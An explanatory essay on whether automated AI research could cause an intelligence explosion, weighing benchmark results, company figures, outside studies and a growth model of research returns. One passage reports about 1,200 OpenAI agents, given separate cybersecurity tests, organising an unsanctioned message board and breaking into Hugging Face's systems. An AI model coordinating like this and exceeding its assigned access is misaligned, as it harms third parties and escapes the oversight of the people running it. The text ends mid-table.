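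The environment also supplies permission, which the four roles leave out. In Luuk's simulation of a digital field, the superintelligence was 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary researcher. When ten of the hundred useful ideas also needed a slow approval, its advantage fell to 2.8 times, because a researcher who wastes little time on bad ideas spends a larger share of the time waiting for approval. Companies or governments could therefore slow the loop even where no physical process slows it. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is a small example.

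Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits of this kind. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power are outside the systems and should stay there, so that an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes them as expecting recursive self-improvement to be no exception to the usual slow spread of new technology. Narayanan was more guarded in a keynote speech at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published in the newsletter as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). There he defends their framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, arrives. This qualification leaves open the possibility that a fast enough loop inside the companies might weaken the limits outside them.

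### Where the division breaks down

Classifying the positions by the role they give the environment works less well for the view that current models are the wrong kind of system. Still, people who hold that view could also say that current models learn too little from their environment once training ends. Chen and colleagues arrange the ways a system can improve during use by how long the improvement lasts. A corrected answer helps only with the current task, a temporary change to the weights lasts for a session, and changes to the harness can build up indefinitely. Someone who doubts current models would say that notes in a harness are a poor substitute for changes to the model itself.

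What a system learns depends on how much experience it gets and how much it learns from each piece. At four full-size training runs a year, a learner that needs ten runs to see what goes wrong will wait two and a half years, and one that needs ten thousand will wait 2,500 years. Most of the second delay is better attributed to the learner than to the environment, since a better learner would need fewer runs. The environment accounts for the two and a half years that even the better learner has to wait.

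Comparing an AI system with a person can help show whether the limitation is in the system or in the data. If an engineer can learn to predict failures from a set of records and the AI system can't, the records contain the necessary information and the limitation is in the system. If neither can, they need data from more runs.

Diminishing returns don't fit the division at all. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't improve with a larger brain, more chips or more games to learn from, because the game itself sets the limit. Research is far less limited, but it can also become harder because people have already found the easier ideas, even if a better researcher or a bigger laboratory may reach the next one sooner.

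Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reports that Chalmers counted diminishing returns among the "structural obstacles" to an explosion, along with limits on how intelligent anything could be. Chalmers kept these apart from disasters, a lack of desire to build the necessary systems, and deliberate prevention. Chan and colleagues likewise list diminishing returns separately from shortages of chips and data.

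Ord describes two sources of diminishing returns: a "fishing-out effect", in which later ideas are harder to find, and a "stepping-on-toes effect", in which researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The first comes from the problem itself, but the second depends on how researchers organise their work, so AI systems that coordinated better than people do could reduce it.

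### Society as the route to an explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas agree with Chollet that intelligence extends beyond the individual mind, but they think an explosion will come from the social surroundings that he treats as a bottleneck.

They argue partly from history, claiming that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new ways for minds to work together rather than from better brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to do things that none of their members fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without knowing what the accounting system did for the wider economy.

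They also point to current reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In an earlier study, they and other researchers found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 write something like a debate, questioning different viewpoints and checking them against each other. The models did better on hard problems when the researchers encouraged these debates. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the debates more common, even without instructions to debate.

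This suggests that argument is a useful way to think, even for one model. It doesn't show that a million agents would outperform a thousand, since a single model produced the whole debate. Chan and colleagues describe an incident closer to what Evans and colleagues have in mind. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests to complete alone. The agents set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can evidently organise themselves without being told to, at least for hacking. Research would also require them to disagree usefully and to recognise which of them was right.

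Evans and colleagues expect future agents to split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and recombine the results. They think developers should put as much effort into designing institutions for these agents, with defined roles like judge and jury, as into the agents themselves. People would remain in the system, working alongside hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions.

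They write that the explosion is "already here" in a real sense, and the historical cases they cite unfolded over centuries or far longer. So someone could accept their whole account and still doubt that years of AI progress will happen in months. Keeping people in the system might slow progress if the agents often had to wait for them. But the article undermines one step in Chollet's reasoning. A mind that depends on a society can improve quickly if the society can, and a society of software agents can grow and reorganise much faster than a human one.

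Hutter is less sure that size helps. He agrees that a larger society could produce more inventions a year, and that the society as a whole might become more intelligent even if its members didn't. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no reason to assume that a colony keeps getting more intelligent as it grows. He also finds no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

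### Whether speed counts as intelligence

Hutter mainly asks whether making a mind faster makes it more intelligent. He imagines software minds living in a simulated world, on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their world speed up equally, the only change the minds notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the simulation run faster, but the minds' decisions are no better than before.

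The result changes if only the world or only the mind speeds up. A faster world gives the mind more information for each decision but less time to consider it. A faster mind can think longer about everything it observes. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with the same information.

He doesn't think speed and intelligence are the same thing. If two programs always give the same answers and one is faster, it isn't obvious that the faster one is more intelligent. A dog that thought a thousand times faster would still not learn algebra. Ord similarly says that recent economic models of the loop describe a "labour explosion" more than an explosion of intelligence, because they mostly measure how efficiently AI runs.

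The definition based on pace avoids this problem. If a hundred times as much AI labour produced ten years of progress in a few months, that would be an intelligence explosion even if no single system could solve a problem that its predecessor couldn't. Good's argument requires more, because he expected each machine to be a better designer, not just a faster one.

Intelligence might also have a maximum. Hutter uses a definition he helped develop, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each system's score, between 0 and 1, is its average performance across all possible environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An ideal system called AIXI has the highest possible score, though no real computer could run it. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the maximum but says he can't rule it out.

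A score with a maximum can still rise steeply on a graph if it is rescaled. If a chess program's score I rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999, 1/(1 − I) rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess, where the last improvement is tiny, but a tiny advantage can decide who wins a competition.

He also says that an explosion on a fixed amount of computing power "seems implausible", even with better algorithms. This conflicts with the idea of a software intelligence explosion, but better software lets the same computers run more minds, and he accepts that a larger society could invent things faster. So his doubt applies much more to how intelligent each mind could become than to how quickly they could make progress together.

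An AI company would be somewhere between his cases. Its researchers would speed up, and so would their small software experiments to some extent, but large training runs would speed up less and laboratory work hardly at all. A researcher that thought a hundred times as fast as a person would wait what felt like 25 years for a three-month training run. It could spend that time studying earlier results and planning the next run, but how much it gained would depend on how much it could still learn from those results.

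## Evidence on whether current models can do AI research

Thinking faster makes an AI more useful for research only if it can do research at all, and people who hold the first two positions disagree about whether current models can. It is now fairly clear that models can write research code, run experiments and improve almost anything that a program can score, sometimes far better than people can. They have done much worse on open-ended questions, where a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. The two camps still disagree about how much AI progress depends on open-ended work and how long models will stay bad at it.

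### How long a task models can complete

The forecasts that AI will automate months-long projects rely on METR's time horizons. According to Anthropic, the horizon at a 50% success rate was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon grew 180-fold in two years.

A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% and about three hours at 80%.

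Which figure matters more depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. If a program can check the result, a company can run an agent five times on a task it completes half the time and have a 97% chance of at least one success, as long as the failures are independent. A 50% success rate is much less useful if an experienced researcher has to spend a day checking each attempt.

METR's tasks are also becoming too easy. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from too little data. Mythos Preview is already near the longest horizon the tasks can measure, so they can't show whether a newer model's horizon is 20 hours or 200, which is more than a month of full-time work (about 160 hours).

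The blog post *METR Time Horizons* also notes that the tasks cover only coding, which AI companies have concentrated on, so models might complete all of them without reaching human-level ability elsewhere. This matters less for AI research than for most work because so much of AI research is coding, but the tasks still don't measure the rest of it.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic tests every new Claude model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

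This is strong evidence that models can outperform people at a small, well-defined piece of AI research. It doesn't mean that Anthropic could train its largest models 52 times faster, because engineers have already spent years speeding up the code that trains them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists similar results from other groups, including agents that beat human experts at optimising models of about GPT-2's level.

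An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 came closer to a full research project. A team of Claude agents worked on the AI safety question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how far a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, for example, a method that scored 70 would have closed half the gap.

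Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the comparison exaggerates their skill. But the agents cost only about $22 an hour, and a company can easily buy more hours. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells, which is a more serious weakness because a method that works only on small models does little to improve the next large one.

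Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. An agent with a score to aim for can try something, check whether the score rises, and try again. People who expect an intelligence explosion soon think such a system can already do everything else, while those who doubt current models think it still needs someone to define success.

### Questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested how AI agents do research when nobody supplies a score. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave each paper's main question to an agent and asked the original authors, who had already spent months on that question, to grade the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

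One question was about personas, the characters a language model can adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model that works with tables no longer resembles the data it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, web access and separate credit for GPUs.

The agents handled the engineering better than most of the team had expected. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People had to fix one bug in the software around the model but didn't help with the research.

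The agents' research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1, both clear rejections. The authors saw some of the agents' first ideas as similar to their own and found a few minor results interesting, but neither agent made substantial progress on its question.

The agents gave up their best ideas too early. Each first tested its most ambitious hypothesis on a small or artificial dataset, got a disappointing result and moved on to something safer. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

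The agents also made little use of criticism. Each could ask another copy of the model to review a draft, and in about 15 rounds of revision the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

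A longer deadline alone probably wouldn't have helped the agents much, because they abandoned their main ideas within the first ten hours and stopped before running out of time or money. Still, six days is a short time for a question that took the original researchers months, and no human team worked to the same deadline.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the faults, such as exceeding the nine-page limit, aren't a matter of taste. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, helped run the study. The team published the reviews, and it released the logs and the agent's paper for the question whose original paper is now public.

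A bigger limitation is that the study covers only two questions and one main model. The team repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of Claude or its harness is unlikely to explain the result. The study is good evidence about mid-2026 agents, but stronger models have come out since, so it is much weaker evidence about agents in 2027.

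### Research inside the companies

Anthropic also tracks how much of its own research Claude does. It says Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision.

Ramez Naam, a futurist who expects fast progress but no explosion, points out that AI completed none of the research tasks in the same data entirely by itself. He reads the data as showing that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, but that "leading" a task is one level below full autonomy because people still set the direction and step in when something goes wrong.

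Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is a reason to take this projection seriously. But AI presumably took over the easiest quarter of the work first, and the rest may include the kind of question on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the tasks, so the 26% figure depends partly on Claude's assessment of itself.

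Another Anthropic test measures research judgement more directly. Anthropic staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher chose the wrong next step. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the better answer 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview gave the better answer 64% of the time in April 2026.

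Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had made a mistake, the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, since all of them were tested on the same moments. It suggests that their judgement about the next step in a session is improving, though choosing that step is easier than deciding whether a whole project is worth doing.

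OpenAI's figures show weaker performance. The company recorded how often its models completed internal research tasks with and without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam calculates that the models' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026, with no clear improvement by July. According to the news site Help Net Security, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

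Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. These results are more credible than a company's account of its successes, because OpenAI had good reason to publish more impressive numbers. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page safety document.

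### What staff say and what outsiders could check

Employees of AI companies think the models make them much more productive. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers estimated their output with Mythos Preview relative to what it would be without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated around 12 times as much, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

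Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought in informal polls and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic's code records don't rely on self-assessment, but they measure only code output. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code isn't necessarily better.

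METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line of code is as useful as before, the increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether each line is as useful as before.

Randomised trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR found that early-2025 models slowed down experienced software developers. In a later trial, newer models seemed to speed developers up, but some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to make much faster. METR (2026) therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than in the raw data. Developers also now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took.

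METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best outside evidence on how these companies use their models. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who understood METR to conclude that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

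This supports the first position's claim that current models are already useful in AI research, but also shows that people are still essential to it. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to more complex work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

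KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated how much research was accelerating. A company may want to look advanced to investors and safe to regulators, so its incentives can bias its figures in either direction.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in who set the goal and who judged the result. Five of the seven results in the table are figures that AI companies reported about themselves.

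| Evidence | Result | Who set the goal | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks of known length | 50% success at 16 hours or more | METR | METR |
| Speeding up training code | 52 times as fast | Anthropic | Timing and correctness checks at Anthropic |
| A weak model supervising a strong one | 97% of the gap | Anthropic | A score that Anthropic chose in advance |
| Next step in a research session | Better than the person's 64% of the time | Anthropic's researchers | A Claude model |
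| Share of AI research that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic's researchers | Claude models |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks | 86% success without help on the shortest | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI |
| Two unpublished papers | 2 and 1 out of 6 | Outside researchers | The same outside researchers |

An agent that speeds up code can check its work by timing the code, but one that studies personas cannot use a single measure to decide when to stop. It has to decide which personas to test, how much data would be enough, and whether a negative result means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small.

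Benchmark designers also remove many of the difficulties of ordinary work by writing complete instructions, providing the necessary files and making sure the task has a solution. A researcher's request to an agent may be vague or depend on a conversation from last week. Naam compares the 15-minute horizon at OpenAI with the four hours he would expect from GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks. This is a 16-fold difference, but he warns that the two sets of tasks aren't alike.

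This difference is weaker evidence against the first position than it seems. Suppose 14% of OpenAI's tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as unclear instructions. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model would then have to complete 93% of the remaining tasks. An 80% horizon at OpenAI would therefore correspond to a 93% horizon on a benchmark with perfect instructions, and horizons get much shorter as the required success rate rises. Clearer requests might close much of the gap without a more capable model.

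OpenAI's standard is also strict because it counts only tasks completed without any help. An agent that asks one question and then does six hours of good work fails, even though it has saved its user most of a day. This is the right way to judge whether AI could run the loop alone, but a measure of how much AI helps researchers should count that work as a success.

Naam's main argument holds despite these objections. Automated research would require an agent to complete many tasks in a row. If an eight-hour project consisted of 32 separate 15-minute tasks, and the agent had an 86% chance of completing each, it would finish the whole project less than 1% of the time. Agents do better on long benchmark tasks because they can find and correct their own mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues' agents corrected their engineering mistakes well but were much worse at correcting mistakes in research design.

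An AI system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop at a major conference in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Peer review may be a fairer test of open-ended research because human scientists face it too, but the results can mislead, since anyone can generate many papers with little effort, submit them all and report only those accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

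Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using graders who knew the questions extremely well, but this took so much work that they could study only two papers. The one acceptance is compatible with the two expert rejections, since it shows that an AI system can sometimes produce a passable paper and they show that it often can't produce a good one.

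### How much open-ended research AI progress needs

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score. Which of the first two positions is right depends on that proportion. Anthropic's single-digit estimate for the work of setting direction implies that open-ended research is a small share of the work, but that share could still determine how much the rest achieves.

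Anthropic's weak supervision project suggests that people can turn some open questions into tasks that can be scored. The researchers defined the gap to close, and the agents did the remaining work. A company could have its best researchers write such definitions, but a bad one would set thousands of agents to work on the wrong problem. The failure to transfer to larger models is a small example, because the agents improved the score without fully solving the problem Anthropic cared about.

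### The comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel thinks models will soon become as good at AI research as they have at mathematics. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes his argument. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, OpenAI reported that a model had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Patel says the model took 88 hours to solve the problem, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

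His reason to expect the same in AI research is that models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in every field where a computer can check the answers and a model can practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research has these properties, and that much of it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

If Patel is right, the change could be sudden. He says models already work at about ten times human speed. They could also work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so each would do about 42 times as much as a person, close to his estimate of 50. The calculation assumes that the models never have to wait for an experiment.

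Mathematics is good evidence that models can go from hopeless to superb very quickly, so today's failures may not be permanent. The comparison with AI research is weaker because a result from an experiment on a small model may not hold at a larger scale, while a proof is settled once a proof checker accepts it.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents also lacked the persistence Patel describes when they had no proof to aim for. They stopped early, after a few failed experiments, with most of their credit unspent. Models seem to persist when a checker keeps showing that their work is unfinished, but they may not persist on questions where they have to judge that for themselves.

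Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules a player has to discover by playing. It succeeds the puzzles Chollet designed to test how well a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score was 0.50% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which allows a fair comparison between companies.

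This is harder for sceptics to dismiss than a rise on a coding test, because the games reward learning and people can solve all of them. But the score depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model. With a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Sceptics could say that this software supplied part of the missing ability, though people who expect an explosion could reply that automated researchers will have it too.

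Players of the games also learn whether they have won, while researchers seldom get such clear feedback. To train better research judgement in the same way, a company would need a reliable way to tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide this, since Claude found many of the same faults in its own papers as the experts did.

Both papers were bad, though, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A different AI reviewer, developed at Stanford, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A fairer test would check whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. If they can, companies could use reinforcement learning to train the skill that agents lacked in this study, and the main evidence for the second position might soon be out of date.

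## Evidence on whether automated research would accelerate itself

If companies learn to train AI systems in research judgement, those systems might eventually do all of AI research. Progress would then accelerate only if each improvement added enough research labour to make up for the rising difficulty of finding the next one. Estimates from past research suggest that progress could accelerate, but they are too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. Inside today's companies, the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is probably still too weak to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

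### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues model the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it by the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If this year's methods need a third as much as last year's, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. E is effective research labour, which includes human and automated researchers and gives better ones more weight.

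λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make progress only 1.6 times as fast, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work.

β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a fixed workforce can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1, a workforce that could raise A by 10% a month before the doubling can raise it by only 5% a month afterwards.

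While people do the research, E grows when companies hire. After full automation, E grows when A does. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers or makes each one more capable. If labour rises in proportion to A, as Chan and colleagues assume, E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

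(1/A) dA/dt = k^λ A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, A grows at a steady exponential rate. If r is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

### A loop that accelerates and one that fades

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. When A doubles, the workforce doubles too, which makes progress 2.64 times as fast. But problems also get harder, which divides that speed by 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

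In one scenario, the first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software improvements today. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months and nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Now suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0, values chosen for illustration. Doubling the workforce makes progress only 1.62 times as fast, while the harder problems halve the speed, so each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. The table shows how long a given number of doublings takes in each case, with steady growth for comparison.

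| Doublings completed | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Steady growth (r = 1) | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 10.5 months | 13.5 months | 17 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 22.5 months | 36 months |
| 9 | 17 months | 40.5 months | 107 months |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. This can't happen, so the equation must stop working before then. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before that.

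The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would become ten times faster in about 23 months instead of 17.

An r below 1 also allows a short burst, like the one that could happen if Chollet is right about science. In the fading case, if automation multiplied the workforce by a hundred overnight, progress would become 25 times faster, and the nine doublings would take about four months instead of 107.

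A burst of progress from automated research requires a sudden jump in labour and enough chips to run the new workforce's experiments. If companies automated research gradually over several years, the burst would be spread out and might look like ordinary fast progress.

### Estimates from past research

The values in the accelerating case are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill of the research organisation Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared growth in the number of papers in each field, their measure of research effort, with how fast the field's software had improved.

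The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, meaning there is a 90% chance that the true value lies in that range if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values well below 1.

The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort because ideas move between fields. The Transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a network. This idea was heavily inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. Paper counts also leave out the people at companies who train models and publish nothing.

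Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method using data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing accounted for roughly two-thirds of research costs, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software quality roughly tripled each year, so output grew slightly more slowly than input, which makes r about 0.96.

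The estimate for language models is clearly above the threshold of 1 by one method and almost exactly 1 by the other. Both estimates include progress made while the supply of chips was growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if that supply stopped growing and extra labour could only partly replace chips, all their estimates would fall by about two-thirds, to below 1.

### Why r may be higher or lower

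The second method's result depends heavily on how fast software is improving. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho argues that the estimate of threefold improvement a year is probably too low. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The table shows what r would be for each of these rates if OpenAI's inputs grew as Ho and Whitfill estimated.

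| Improvement in software each year | r |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 |

Ho's uncertainty about this number alone is enough to move r from a value that implies a clear slowdown to one that implies very rapid acceleration. The uncertainty is so large partly because AI companies rarely publish how much computing power they used to train their recent models. The estimates also tend to leave out much of the progress in later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, and in the software around the model. Including that progress would raise r.

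OpenAI's inputs are also only part of the effort behind its progress, since the company uses ideas from universities. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth rate of total research input and again make r higher.

But some of the measured progress may come from using existing inventions at a larger scale, not from new discoveries. One group of researchers compared the Transformer with an older design called an LSTM. In small training runs, the LSTM needed about six times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach the same performance. In runs with 30 times as much computing power, the LSTM needed 26 times as much as the Transformer. The Transformer's design was the same in both cases.

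An estimate of r that treats this growing advantage as new research will be too high if the supply of chips is fixed. Ho's tenfold figure has the same problem, because part of that progress may come from using old ideas in bigger training runs. His faster rate therefore can't simply replace the older one in the calculation.

Ho also thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. This could make r higher or lower. AI systems can filter data and write practice problems, so automated researchers might improve data quickly. But if better data depends on human experts or slow measurements, extra automated researchers would help much less.

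The estimates are also limited because they measure how efficiently companies train models, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently companies run them. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether r is similar for both. The true r would be higher than estimated if one brilliant system were worth more than many mediocre ones.

Finally, economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply that effort many times over. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments.

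These estimates make acceleration plausible, but not more likely than not. The most favourable figures rely on papers as a measure of effort or on a very uncertain rate of software progress, and they also assume that chips wouldn't limit research.

### How strong the loop is today

The condition r > 1 applies when AI does all the research. Today, people do much of it, so a 1% improvement in software raises total research effort by only s%, where s is less than 1. Progress can keep accelerating by itself if r × s is above 1. With an r of 1.4, for example, s would only have to exceed about 0.7, so acceleration could become self-sustaining before AI did all the research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, similarly raises the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

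Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop had reached this point. They put r at about 1, because software quality and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. To measure how better software affects research, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimated that each doubling of software quality adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

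If r is 1, research effort must double each time software quality doubles. A doubling spread over 4.5 points is an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured this effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues used the survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had multiplied their output by four. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Each doubling of software quality would then raise research effort by just under half, instead of doubling it.

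The calculation is rough. The survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The estimate also measures how much more people get done, while research effort includes chips as well as labour. If labour makes up a third of research effort, the increase is only about 3% per point.

The conclusion also depends on r being about 1. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs triple, r is about 2.1. The table shows how these choices change the result.

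| Improvement in software each year | What the fourfold gain applies to | r | s | r × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | All research effort | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
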